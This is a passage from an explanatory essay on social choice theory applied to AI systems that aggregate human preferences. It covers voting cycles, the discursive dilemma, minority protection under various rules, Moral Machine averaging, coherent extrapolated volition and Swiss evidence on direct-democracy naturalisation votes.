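|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Voter 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Voter 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each voter is consistent, but a majority considers the dam safe, a majority considers it useful, and a majority votes against building it. The philosopher Philip Pettit called this the discursive dilemma. Lawyers had already noticed a version of it in courts, where a majority of judges may accept each point needed to find a defendant liable, even though most of the judges find her not liable.

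The AI builds the dam if it asks only about safety and usefulness and draws the conclusion itself, but not if it asks only whether to build. Both procedures follow a majority, so the choice of questions determines whether the dam is built.

Christian List and Pettit proved in 2002 that, for connected questions like these, no method can accept every consistent set of individual answers, treat all voters alike and all questions alike, and still guarantee consistent and complete collective answers.

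This is a serious problem for an AI that fills the gaps between polls by interpreting earlier results. If it polled people on safety in March and on usefulness in June, it might sincerely conclude that the public had approved the dam, when most people would have voted against it.

### Is the popular will an illusion?

In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), the political scientist William Riker used these results to argue against populism, by which he meant the view that governments must do what the people want, as revealed by voting. He argued that if the outcome depends on the method of counting or the order of the votes, there is often no popular will to discover. Riker wrote that populism fails "merely because it is empty" (quoted in Ingham, 2013, *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*).

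Mackie replied in *Democracy Defended* (2003) that majority cycles are rare in real politics. He has a point when people choose among a few options. If voters rank three options at random, a cycle occurs about 6 per cent of the time with three voters and about 9 per cent of the time with a very large electorate. More options make cycles more likely. But people don't rank options at random, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even small systematic departures from randomness can make cycles much less likely.

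The reply is weaker when people divide something up. Ingham considers an assembly that divides a budget among three categories. Even though every member prefers compromises to extremes, there is almost never a Condorcet winner, and if there were one, a tiny change in the members' preferences could eliminate it. With several categories, some majority can nearly always find a trade that benefits all its members and leaves others worse off.

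Ingham also thinks Mackie misreads the experimental evidence. Mackie cites laboratory committees that settled on a decision instead of endlessly changing it. But a committee can stop voting even though a majority would prefer another option, so a settled decision doesn't show that the members' preferences are free of cycles.

So Mackie's reply works best for questions such as whether to build the dam, and Riker's argument for questions such as who gets the electricity. An AI that allocates power, water and medicine would constantly face the second kind. Even then, a vote can show that a majority clearly rejects a particular proposal, although no proposal exists that every majority would accept.

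Riker used his argument to defend a modest form of representative government, in which voters mainly elect and remove officials. Ingham draws nearly the opposite conclusion, because nobody has to work out what citizens want collectively if they decide for themselves. When officials decide for them, someone has to explain what it means to respond to the public even though some majority would object to whatever the officials decide.

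This is an argument for the polling design over the consortium, but it depends on how much the citizens decide. If the AI picks the options and the order of the votes, the citizens control only part of the decision.

### Ways out

One way to avoid cycles is to find questions on which people's preferences have a simple structure. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that cycles can't occur among an odd number of voters if their preferences are single-peaked. This means that the options can be placed along a line so that each voter has a favourite and likes the options on either side less the further they are from it.

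Suppose five delegates want the dam to be 0, 20, 40, 60 and 100 metres high. The middle choice, 40 metres, beats any other height, because three delegates will support it against a higher dam and three against a lower one. The delegate who wants 100 metres gains nothing by asking for 200, because the middle choice stays the same.

Discussion might help by getting people to agree on what the question is about, even if they still disagree about the answer. List and colleagues compared people's preferences before and after organised deliberation and found evidence consistent with this idea. Ingham thinks neither the theory nor the evidence is strong enough to rely on. If deliberation has this effect, that is a reason to prefer a consortium or a citizens' assembly to a quick poll. But it won't help much with dividing the electricity, because the possible divisions don't lie along a single line.

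Another approach is to use a Condorcet-consistent rule, which always picks the Condorcet winner if there is one and has a procedure for choosing if there isn't. Such a rule would have picked the wind farm in the first example, so it is a clear improvement on plurality rule there. When there is a cycle, however, reasonable rules disagree. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters:

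- 4 voters rank the options A, B, C.
- 4 rank them A, C, B.
- 9 rank them B, C, A.
- 4 rank them C, A, B.
- 2 rank them C, B, A.

Three rules applied to these ballots produce three different winners.

| Rule | What happens | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count (2, 1 or 0 points) | C gets 25 points, B gets 24 and A gets 20 | C |
| Instant runoff | C has the fewest first places and drops out; A then beats B by 12 to 11 | A |
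| Ranked pairs | A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8; the rule ignores the narrowest win, A over B | B |

Only ranked pairs is Condorcet-consistent. Its choice of B is sensible because it overrules the smallest majority, but 12 of the 23 voters still prefer A to B. In the electricity example, ranked pairs would need a tie-break because every proposal loses by the same margin.

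A lottery could also break a cycle. The AI might give X, Y and Z a one-in-three chance each, so that no proposal wins just because someone put it last. If the AI drew again every day, each bloc would get roughly a third of the electricity over a year. Lotteries suit repeated decisions like this much better than a one-time decision such as whether to flood a valley. People would need a way to check that the draw was fair, since the AI could announce the result it preferred.

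Finally, ballots could collect more information than rankings. Each voter might grade every option as excellent, good, acceptable, poor or terrible, and the AI could rank the options by their median grades. This method meets all five of Arrow's conditions when they are adapted for grades. Arrow said in a 2012 interview that asking voters for grades "changes the nature of voting", and that his theorem hadn't covered grading.

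But grades are useful only if voters mean roughly the same thing by them, since one person's "good" may be another's "excellent". Voters may also exaggerate when the grades decide which option wins, as they might in a vote weighted by intensity.

### Committees can cycle too

None of these theorems depends on the number of voters being large. If the three blocs each sent a delegate to a consortium, the delegates could go round the same cycle as the public. Requiring a supermajority doesn't always prevent this either. Suppose five delegates rank five possible sites for the dam:

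- Delegate 1: A, B, C, D, E.
- Delegate 2: B, C, D, E, A.
- Delegate 3: C, D, E, A, B.
- Delegate 4: D, E, A, B, C.
- Delegate 5: E, A, B, C, D.

Four of the five delegates prefer A to B, four prefer B to C, four prefer C to D, four prefer D to E, and four prefer E to A. A charter that required four votes out of five would still allow a cycle. Requiring unanimity would prevent the cycle, but then the delegates would never move from the first site they chose.

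Supermajorities do better with the discursive dilemma. If each answer in the dam example needed more than two thirds of the votes, the three contradictory answers could never all pass, because at least one delegate would have to hold all three. But some questions would get no answer, including all three in the example, where each answer has exactly two thirds.

The consortium's advantage is that its members can share control of the agenda. A charter can rotate the chair, fix the order of votes in advance, or let any delegate propose an amendment. Amendments won't eliminate cycles, and may even prolong one, but they make it harder for one person to control the whole process.

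In the polling design, the AI or whoever instructs it may hold all the agenda power. The public can reduce that power by ranking all the options on a single ballot, with a counting rule agreed in advance, so that there is no order of votes to manipulate. Someone would still choose which options to list, and under many counting rules, adding an option that can't win may change which option wins.

### When nobody chooses the rule

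AI systems already combine people's conflicting preferences. Companies train language models partly by asking people which of two answers is better and adjusting the model to fit their replies. Conitzer and colleagues argued in a 2024 position paper that this raises questions of social choice, such as whom to ask and how to combine their replies. Developers who ignore these questions still settle them by default when they choose a training method. The Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* shows that a common method called direct preference optimization favours answers roughly according to their Borda scores, at least under idealised conditions, so developers who use it may be applying a voting rule without having chosen one.

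*Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, August 2026) examined what happens when a model has to choose a rule during a conversation. Du gave three models two people's ratings of five options and asked for a joint recommendation. Half of the 2,000 sets of ratings were randomly generated, and half came from a database of film ratings. In 1,200 sets, two standard rules picked different options. One rule picks the option with the highest total rating, while the other picks the option whose lower rating is highest, so that neither person does too badly.

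In one case, the first person rated option C at 1 and option D at 4, and the second rated C at 9 and D at 4. C has the higher total, 10 against 8, but D is better for whoever is less satisfied. When Du let the models choose the rule, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.6 Plus recommended C, and Claude Sonnet 5 recommended D.

Each model saw each set of ratings under three conditions, for a total of 18,000 responses. The prompt either didn't mention who should choose the rule, reserved that choice for the users, or left it to the model. The table shows the results for the cases where the rules disagreed.

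| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recommended a single option** | | | |
| Prompt doesn't mention who chooses | 93.3% | 97.9% | 96.1% |
| Users keep the choice | 0.08% | 0% | 0% |
| Model may choose | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Picked the highest total, prompt doesn't mention who chooses** | | | |
| Random ratings | 95.5% | 43.9% | 59.2% |
| Film ratings | 55.6% | 26.9% | 60.9% |
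| **Picked the highest total, model may choose** | | | |
| Random ratings | 79.2% | 52.8% | 81.0% |
| Film ratings | 58.3% | 40.5% | 86.0% |

When the prompt didn't mention who should choose, the models nearly always recommended something. If users kept the choice for themselves, the models almost always explained what the different approaches would lead to and asked which one to use. They usually still made a recommendation when both people had the same favourite, so they weren't just refusing to help.

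When Du told the models which rule to use, they got all 1,500 test cases right, so an inability to apply the rules doesn't explain their differing choices. The models also had no settled rules of their own. Repeating the same prompt changed GPT's choice in 8 per cent of cases, Claude's in 20 per cent and Qwen's in 10 per cent.

The study shows that telling an AI to "combine everyone's preferences fairly" can leave much of the decision to the AI. Two systems, or the same system on different days, could follow that instruction faithfully and do different things. The study was about two people choosing a film and didn't test larger groups or longer discussions, so its findings may not apply to 100 million people choosing a dam.

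The obvious remedy is to let people choose the voting rule themselves. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes that a democratic body, such as a deliberative council advised by experts, decide how much weight each group's preferences should get. The council would need its own voting rule, so this doesn't completely solve the problem. A consortium's charter has to specify how its delegates vote, but a poll can easily go ahead without anyone noticing that a rule is missing. The polling design would therefore need a charter too, preferably one that people agreed on before they knew which rule would favour them. If the charter didn't cover a case, the AI could ask, as Du's models did when the choice was left to users.

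## Which rules protect a group that would always be outvoted?

A charter for either design could specify majority rule. That might suit anyone who expects to win at least as often as they lose, but a group that can foresee losing nearly every vote has good reason to want a different rule.

### Losing some votes and losing all of them

Suppose the AI polls 100 people on ten questions, and every poll ends 60 to 40. If each majority is effectively a random 60 people, a typical person wins six polls and has about a 1 in 9,500 chance of losing all ten. If the same 60 people vote together every time, the other 40 lose all ten, though each poll viewed separately looks the same as in the first case.

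The 40 are a persistent minority. The legal scholar Lani Guinier, in *51% of the Vote Should Not Mean 100% of Power*, explains that people accept majority rule partly because they expect majorities to shift. Members of today's majority know that some of their allies may defect, so they treat the losers as they would want to be treated. A majority that never expects to lose has no such reason to be fair. Americans also assume that a group outvoted in one electoral district will win in another and be represented there. Under the polling design, everyone votes in the same district, so an outvoted group cannot win representation elsewhere.

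A majority can do all this without meaning harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes persistent minorities from the victims of majority tyranny. The majority may sincerely try to treat a persistent minority well, but the two groups never agree on what good treatment is. Indigenous peoples in developed countries have often been in this position. If the valley's inhabitants were such a people, people in the cities might offer them modern flats and be puzzled when they refused. People who never win a vote can't correct the majority's biases and have to live in a world that others arranged.

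James Madison worried about majority tyranny in *Federalist 10*, where he complained that governments too often decided by "the superior force of an interested and overbearing majority". In a letter to Thomas Jefferson, he wrote that the defenders of simple democracy had imagined a people who all shared the same interests. The majority's opinion would be the best guide to the common good in such a society, but none had ever existed. Madison hoped that a large republic would contain too many different interests for one of them to dominate. A poll of all humanity would have the largest electorate possible, so his argument offers some hope for the polling design, but the valley's inhabitants would be an even smaller share of that electorate.

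In *Democracy in America* (1835), Alexis de Tocqueville asked where someone wronged by the majority could turn for help. He argued that public opinion, the legislature, the executive and the jury were all forms of the same majority. Under the polling design, a single AI following the majority's instructions might do most of what those institutions do.

### When the losers care more

A group can be ruined by losing a single vote, while losing every vote on matters it hardly cares about may do it little harm. An ordinary ballot doesn't record how strongly voters care about the outcome.

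Kendall and Carey (1968), in *The “Intensity” Problem and Democratic Theory*, describe two couples deciding how to spend an evening. Three of the four people don't much care, but the fourth, Mr Smith, is exhausted and desperately wants to sit and chat. Kendall and Carey deny that a wish deserves to win just because it is intense. Some theorists would say that Mr Smith should obviously get his way, because that is fairer and avoids a quarrel.

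The political scientists Henry Mayo and Robert Dahl both considered what should happen when a lukewarm majority faces a passionate minority of nearly the same size. Mayo granted that letting the majority win would offend common sense and fair play, but thought such cases would hardly ever arise, except perhaps with alienated or permanent minorities. Dahl thought that someone who accepted majority rule in other cases might find it intolerable in this one.

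A poll could ask people how strongly they agree, but anyone can tick "strongly" without giving anything up. Kendall and Carey doubt that the answers would measure intensity in a way that a political system could use.

Dahl thought that no constitutional or procedural rule could solve this problem, according to Wikisum's *Dahl*, a set of student notes on his 1956 book. He considered the courts' power to strike down laws and the equal representation of American states in the Senate, and found that neither solved it. In his view, minorities were safer when most citizens shared basic values that ruled out the worst policies before anyone voted. This is discouraging for an AI that takes instructions from many countries, since their people probably share fewer values than the citizens of one country. Still, the choice of rule can make a large difference even if none solves the problem completely.

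### One example, six rules

Of 100 people, 60 belong to bloc A and live in cities, and 40 belong to bloc B and farm. Policy 1 gives the cities cheaper electricity by rationing the farms' supply. Policy 2 irrigates the farms and taxes the cities to pay for it. The AI can carry out either policy, both or neither. Suppose for now that everyone's gains and losses can be measured on one scale, and that the AI knows them.

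| | Each member of A | Each member of B | Total for all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither policy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy 1 only | +1 | −3 | −60 |
| Policy 2 only | −0.5 | +4 | +130 |
| Both policies | +0.5 | +1 | +70 |

The next table applies six rules. Here *u* is what a person gains from an outcome, and *d* is what they would have if the talks failed.

| Rule | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | Adopt a policy if more people vote for it than against it | Policy 1 only |
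| Two-thirds | Adopt a policy if at least two thirds vote for it | Neither |
| Greatest sum | Choose the outcome with the largest sum of everyone's *u* | Policy 2 only |
| Quadratic voting | *v* votes cost *v*² credits; adopt a policy if more votes are for it than against it | Policy 2 only, if votes match stakes |
| Nash product | Multiply everyone's (*u* − *d*) and choose the largest product, with nobody below *d* | Both |
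| Random ballot | Draw one ballot and do what it says | Policy 1 with 60% probability, policy 2 with 40% |

Majority rule produces the worst of the four outcomes, both for bloc B and in total. It needs no information about how much anyone gains, so it would give the same result if each farmer lost 300 under policy 1 instead of 3.

### Supermajorities

A two-thirds rule doesn't require anyone to compare people's gains either. It protects bloc B from policy 1, because 40 of 100 people are enough to block it. A group smaller than a third gets no such protection, so the rule wouldn't help the valley. Bloc B would also lose policy 2 under this rule, which would have been worth more to the farmers than stopping policy 1.

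The rule favors the status quo, which may already be harmful. Suppose policy 1 was in force when the charter was signed. Repealing it would take 67 votes, and only the 40 farmers want it repealed. The rule would have protected them if it had been adopted before policy 1, but now it keeps them at −3 indefinitely. Supermajority rules can entrench an existing injustice, and the people who benefit from that injustice have a strong reason to recommend such rules.

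The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock weighed two drawbacks when considering how demanding a voting rule should be. The closer a rule is to unanimity, the less likely other people are to impose something on you without your consent. But haggling takes longer, and under full unanimity it could go on almost forever. They argued that self-interested people would choose a rule that minimized the two drawbacks combined, probably something near majority rule. Their argument assumes that people don't belong to strongly opposed groups and are unsure which side they will be on, but Bloc B already knows which side it will be on.

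A two-thirds rule also gives the cities a reason to bargain. Neither policy can pass alone, but everyone prefers both policies to neither, so a package of both would pass by 100 votes to 0. Under majority rule, bloc A would have no reason to offer that package, because it could pass policy 1 by itself and get +1 instead of +0.5. Someone still has to propose the package, which is easier for delegates in a room than for people answering separate questions in a poll.

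### The greatest sum

The economist John Harsanyi gave two well-known arguments for maximising the sum of everyone's gains. In the simpler one, you choose a policy without knowing who you will be, with an equal chance of being anyone. In the example, you have a 60 per cent chance of being in A and a 40 per cent chance of being in B. On average, policy 1 is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 to you, and policy 2 is worth 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.3. Both together are worth 0.7, so if you want the highest average, you choose policy 2 alone.

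Harsanyi's other argument is a theorem he published in 1955. Suppose that each person and society as a whole rank risky options consistently, as the standard theory of rational choice requires. Suppose also that society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. Harsanyi proved that society must then rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities, the numbers that represent each person's ranking. Equal weights require the further assumption that we can compare one person's utility with another's.

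Critics have questioned most of these steps. Amartya Sen objected that numbers which represent someone's choices between gambles needn't measure how well off that person is. Peter Diamond objected that the sum leaves out fairness. If two equally sick patients need the only dose of a medicine, the sum is the same whether a doctor picks one or tosses a coin, but most people think the coin toss is fairer. John Rawls argued that adding up gains treats different people as though they were one person, who can sensibly accept a loss today for a larger gain tomorrow. But a farmer's gain doesn't compensate a city tenant who loses. Someone who didn't know who they would be might also be cautious and choose both policies, because then nobody loses.

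In the example, choosing the greatest sum protects bloc B by making bloc A lose on both policies. If this kept happening, bloc A, the majority, would never get its way, although its losses would be small.

The rule also depends on numbers that nobody can easily check. If B's true gains and losses were only a quarter as large as the table says, the sum would favour both policies. People also do better by overstating their stakes, so many will. If the AI caps claims at 10 and everyone claims the maximum, the outcome is the same as under majority rule, with policy 1 scoring 600 against 400 and policy 2 scoring 400 against 600.

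### A budget of votes

People may be more honest about what matters to them if saying so uses up something they want to keep. Cumulative voting applies this idea to elections. Guinier's *Tests of Political Fairness* describes a city council with five seats, where each voter has five votes and may give them all to one candidate. If bloc A had 60 voters and bloc B had 40, B could give 100 votes to each of two candidates. A's 300 votes would not be enough to give more than 100 to each of four candidates, so B would be sure of two seats. In an ordinary winner-take-all election, A could win all five.

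John Stuart Mill thought in 1861 that methods such as proportional representation and limited voting could make representation more equal (Eisenberg, 2017). Under limited voting, each person has fewer votes than there are seats.

But a council that splits three to two can still outvote B's members every time. Seats give a minority a voice in the discussion, but it also needs to win sometimes. Guinier hoped that cumulative voting would also encourage alliances across racial lines, and she wanted representation to include "the notion of taking turns".

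Quadratic voting, which the economist Glen Weyl developed, gives people a budget of credits to spend on the policies themselves. A person spends 1 credit for one vote, 4 for two, 9 for three and 16 for four. Each additional vote takes more credits than the last, so people stop buying votes when the next one isn't worth the credits. Someone who cares three times as much therefore buys about three times as many votes. If votes match stakes in the example, policy 1 loses by 120 to 60 and policy 2 wins by 160 to 30, the same results as choosing the greatest sum.

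If credits cost money, the rule counts a dollar as equally important to everyone, which favours the rich. A designer could instead give everyone the same number of free credits, but the votes would then show only which question matters more to each person, not whether it matters more to her than to her neighbour. Suppose each person gets 25 credits that have no other use. City voters would spend all of theirs, even though they care less, and each buy about 4.5 votes for policy 1 and 2.2 against policy 2. The farmers would each buy 3 votes against policy 1 and 4 for policy 2. Both policies would pass, by 268 to 120 and by 160 to 134.

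Quadratic voting is also vulnerable to organised groups and fake accounts. One person spends 9 credits to cast three votes, while three people casting one vote each spend only 3 credits in total. A poll run by an AI would need a reliable way to make sure each account belonged to a different person.

### Bargaining

The mathematician John Nash asked in 1950 what deal two rational parties should reach if each could walk away. Under four conditions, he proved, they should choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains over what they would get without a deal. The conditions are:

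- No other available deal would make one party better off without making the other worse off.
- If the parties are in identical positions, they gain equally.
- Changing the scale on which one party's gains are measured doesn't change the deal.
- Removing deals that the parties wouldn't have chosen doesn't change the deal.

Nash's proof also allows lotteries, which the example leaves out. If the status quo is the fallback, adopting both policies is the only outcome that makes everybody better off. It gives each member of A 0.5 and each member of B 1. The condition about scale means nobody has to compare a farmer's gains with a tenant's. If every farmer multiplied her numbers by ten, every product would grow by the same factor and the choice would not change. That removes the simplest reason to exaggerate, though a farmer could still gain by misstating how much she wants one policy compared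 with the other.

The weakness is the fallback, which is what happens if the blocs don't reach a deal. Suppose the charter lets the majority decide in that case. Bloc A's fallback is then policy 1 alone, which gives its members +1, and every other outcome in the table is worse for them. There is still a product to maximise in theory, but A will refuse to bargain unless B can offer something else, such as money.

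The Nash product also gives everyone a veto when it is applied to individuals, because it rules out any outcome that leaves someone below the fallback. Among 100 million people, almost any policy would make somebody worse off, so almost nothing would pass. The rule is more practical for a few groups whose representatives can bargain for them. But then a member can lose even if the group gains, and a family in the valley would again depend on its government.

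### Drawing a ballot

In the long run, a random ballot lets each bloc get its way in proportion to its size. It doesn't require anyone to compare people's gains, and nobody can benefit by lying, since a ballot matters only if it is the one drawn.

Winning that often may still leave a group worse off. Bloc B gets its way 40 per cent of the time, but its members lose 0.2 each on average (0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 3), while each member of A gains 0.4. The farmers would have been better off under a two-thirds rule that led to no action.

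*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) collects other objections from critics: the method leaves too much to chance, ignores everyone but one person, and may be inappropriate for momentous decisions. People may also trust their colleagues' judgement more than that of a random stranger.

Frequent use makes the danger worse. If one ballot in a thousand is cast for something monstrous, the chance of drawing at least one such ballot in a thousand draws is about 63 per cent. An AI that makes decisions all day could reach a thousand draws quickly. A charter could rule out the worst options beforehand, but whoever wrote the list of banned options would have a good deal of agenda power.

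### Averaging people's moral views

An AI could also learn what each person values, average the results and use the average to decide cases that no poll covered. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), by Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues, applied this method to about 18.3 million choices made by 1.3 million people in the Moral Machine, an online survey about driverless cars. Each session presented 13 dilemmas in which a car with failed brakes had to kill one group of people or another.

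The method describes each outcome as a list of features, such as how many pedestrians die. It estimates how much weight each person gives each feature and averages the weights across the population. In a new dilemma, the car would multiply each feature by its average weight, add up the results and choose the outcome with the higher score.

Feffer and colleagues asked how a minority would fare under averaging. They analysed a simplified population of two groups, with identical weights within each group. You can picture a group's weights as an arrow. The groups always agree if their arrows point the same way, disagree on about half of all randomly generated dilemmas if the arrows are at right angles, and always disagree if the arrows point in opposite directions.

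Feffer and colleagues found that when everyone answers honestly, the minority's share of the disputes is the angle between the majority's arrow and the average arrow, divided by the angle between the two groups' arrows. For a minority of 40 per cent, their formula gives these results:

| Angle between the groups | Dilemmas they disagree about | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 39.8% |
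| 90° | 50% | 37.4% |
| 150° | 83% | 25.5% |
| 170° | 94% | 11.0% |

Under averaging, the minority always wins less than 40 per cent, and its share shrinks as the groups disagree more. When the two groups' arrows point in nearly opposite directions, the smaller group's weights mostly cancel part of the larger group's, so the average points roughly where the majority wanted.

The minority does even worse if people answer strategically. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can exaggerate in the other direction until the average matches its own true view. Feffer and colleagues proved that the majority wins every dispute in any stable outcome, meaning one where neither group could do better by changing its report. For a 60–40 split, a stable outcome exists only if the groups' arrows are less than about 138 degrees apart. Beyond that, each group always has a reason to change its answer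 in response to the other.

These results come from a mathematical model, not from watching people cheat on the survey. The model assumes that each group knows the other's size and which way the average points. The researchers argue informally that members of a group needn't conspire, because each already has a reason to exaggerate. The effect would probably be weaker if people had mixed opinions or didn't bother to work out the best lie, although a capable AI assistant could do this for them.

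If the median weight for each feature is used instead of the average, no individual can gain by lying, but in this model the majority then wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. A random ballot would let the 40 per cent minority win 40 per cent of disputes. Both figures count disputes won without considering how much each one mattered. The model also gives every arrow the same length, so a group with far more at stake has no more influence than any other group of its size.

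In his summary of the paper, Feffer (2023) adds that a real car might have options the survey left out, such as warning the pedestrians. He and his co-authors doubt that a better formula would be enough, and recommend giving people a chance to debate their differences.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

All these methods start from what people say they want or the choices they have made. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a very powerful AI should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and should consider how people would have developed by growing up together.

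Yudkowsky imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A wouldn't help him. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

A direct vote has the same fault on a larger scale, since it records decisions that people might regret if they understood more. Yudkowsky expected that as people became wiser, their decisions would come to match their volitions, and direct votes could then take over.

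The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes cohere, which isn't the same as finding a majority. Coherence increases as more people agree and as they feel more strongly or have more settled reasons, and it decreases as more people object. A wish counts for less if it is muddled (self-contradictory), if the AI can't predict it reliably, or if the AI has to extrapolate so far that the person would no longer recognise it. Yudkowsky wrote that a weak, muddled preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might be outweighed by a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent.

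He also thought that blocking something should take less agreement than doing it. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That wouldn't justify pushing people to fill their lives with cheesecake now, but it might justify stopping them from destroying existing cheesecakes. A forecast of what people will want could easily be wrong, and blocking something by mistake usually does less damage than doing it by mistake.

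In the two-policy example, the farmers' strong objection would probably stop policy 1. The cities object mildly to policy 2, and objections get extra weight, but Yudkowsky gave no formula for that weight, so nobody can work out whether policy 2 would pass. Like a supermajority rule, the preference for blocking also makes an existing injustice harder to undo.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, gives the example of animal welfare. Most people wouldn't gain much from hurting animals in a world with superintelligent AI, so even a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent it. Where people's wishes don't cohere, as with pizza toppings, the AI should leave them alone. But it can't do that when it has to divide a river's water between them.

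Arbital compares this weighing of strong wishes to a parliament that the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested for settling disagreements between moral theories. Each delegate has limited influence and can use most of it on the issues that matter most to them. In Bostrom's original version, if the delegates can't agree, a randomly chosen one decides everything. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that this fallback gives enormous power to anyone who wants to hurt others. Suppose 1 per cent of people would create a hell for everyone else, who value that hell at −100 and the best outcome at 1. If the talks fail, everyone else faces an average loss of 1 from the spiteful group and an average gain of at most 0.99 from the rest. That is slightly worse for them than getting nothing, so the 1 per cent can demand nearly everything in return for a deal. Yudkowsky agreed in 2023 that this was reason enough not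 to use a random dictator as the fallback.

Yudkowsky abandoned part of the original scheme within days of writing it. He worried that the rules about weighing agreement would force every later change to be a compromise, including any attempt to replace the rules themselves. He decided that a sufficiently strong win might require rewriting the whole system. The AI therefore no longer had to start with the protection for strong minorities, though humanity might choose it later.

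Critics charged that Yudkowsky's proposal could allow majority tyranny, and asked why the AI shouldn't give each person their own wish instead of combining everyone's. He replied that a collective system could later decide to give individuals complete control over their own lives, but an individual system could never turn itself into a collective one, so any mistake in its starting rules would last forever. He also argued that somebody would have to decide who counts as an individual. An AI that extrapolated only what a six-month-old baby wants might never help it become an adult, because babies don't have that ambition.

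Eliezer Yudkowsky admitted that 80 per cent of extrapolated humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent, and called this "a real possibility". But he refused to write a bill of rights into the system. He said that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong, and would be imposing his own morality on everyone else. He thought humanity would probably adopt such a bill once the system was running.

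His caution about his own judgement is reasonable, but leaving rights out is also a choice, and the 20 per cent would bear most of the risk. Better information may change the minds of voters who oppose a mosque because they have false beliefs about Muslims, but not necessarily those of city voters who already understand that policy 1 hurts farmers. A farmer who loses an actual poll can ask for a recount. If the AI instead predicts what better-informed voters would want, she would have to take its word for what everyone, including her, would have chosen. That would make it very hard to meet Christiano's requirement that people be able to see that others are treating them as equals.

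Yudkowsky did consider one safeguard, a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome before the AI acted and either approve it or switch the AI off. The Judge couldn't amend the outcome, so they could save the 20 per cent only by cancelling the project for everyone.

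## Do minorities fare worse when citizens vote directly?

An outvoted group has good reason to fear a majority poll, but elected delegates may share the majority's prejudices. The best test would be to have voters and representatives decide the same questions about the same minority in the same places, and something close to this happened in Switzerland.

### Citizenship by popular vote

Foreigners who want to become Swiss citizens apply to the municipality where they live. In the period researchers have studied most closely, applicants first needed 12 years' residence. Federal and cantonal authorities then checked their background, and local officials interviewed them about their language skills, integration and finances. The municipality held the final vote, usually three to five years after the application. In the early 1990s, citizens voted on each applicant in about 79 per cent of municipalities,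 mostly by raising their hands at a local assembly. Elected councils decided in about 20 per cent.

In July 2003 the Swiss Federal Court ruled against secret ballots on citizenship. Rejected applicants have a right to appeal, so whoever rejects them must give reasons, and people casting secret ballots don't give any. Many towns with open assemblies tried to keep their votes by treating the complaints raised at the meeting as the reasons. In 2004 the court said it would tolerate this only temporarily. Several cantons then passed laws giving the decision to councils, and about 600 municipalities switched to council decisions.

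Hainmueller and Hangartner, in *Does Direct Democracy Hurt Immigrant Minorities?* (2019), measured the share of eligible foreigners who became citizens each year in about 1,400 municipalities from 1991 to 2009. Under popular votes, this share averaged 2 per cent. Switching to a council raised it by about 1.2 percentage points, or roughly 60 per cent (with a margin of error from 44 to 79 per cent). They estimate that without the switch, about 12,000 fewer immigrants would have become citizens over five years.

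Residents of towns that held popular votes might have had different attitudes to begin with from residents of towns that had councils. Hainmueller and Hangartner therefore compared each town with itself before and after the switch, rather than simply comparing the two groups, and subtracted the change over the same years in towns that hadn't switched. For example, if the rate rose from 2 to 4 per cent in a town that switched and from 2 to 2.8 per cent in a town that didn't, the estimated effect would be 2 minus 0.8, or 1.2 percentage points.

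This comparison is valid only if the two groups of towns would otherwise have had similar trends. Several checks suggest that they would have. Rates in the switching towns showed no unusual trend in the five years before the change. Towns that kept their old system saw no unusual rise around the time of the rulings, so the publicity alone doesn't explain the result. Immigrants married to Swiss citizens can apply through a separate route controlled by a federal office, and the switch had no effect on their numbers.

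Better applicants don't explain the initial rise either. People whose cases came up just after the switch had applied years earlier, when they couldn't have known that a council would decide. The effect also grew with time. The rate rose by about 50 per cent in the first year and by more than 100 per cent in the following years, according to Hainmueller and Hangartner's summary of their study.

The gains went mainly to the least popular applicants, those from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia, while applicants from Italy, Spain and Portugal gained little or nothing. The switch made a large difference in towns where many people voted for the Swiss People's Party, the main anti-immigration party, and almost none where few did.

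### Why did councils accept more people?

Hainmueller and Hangartner think the councils accepted more people because they had to justify each refusal. Swiss law allows a municipality to reject someone for poor language skills or weak integration, but not for their origin or religion. Voters could ignore this rule without consequences, while councillors had to record their reasons, which a court could review if the applicant appealed.

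The researchers considered other explanations. The rate kept rising, whereas it would have jumped and then fallen back if councils had merely worked through applications faster. Councillors may have known more about the applicants, but voters often had plenty of information too, from official leaflets or from questioning applicants at the assembly.

The possibility that councillors were simply more tolerant than voters is harder to rule out. The People's Party's share of council seats closely matched its local share of the vote, which suggests that councils broadly reflected local opinion. Hainmueller and Hangartner add that greater tolerance should have helped all groups about equally, whereas the gains were concentrated among the least popular groups. But greater tolerance could also have produced this pattern, because if voters already accepted almost every German applicant, even a very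 tolerant council would have had few more to accept.

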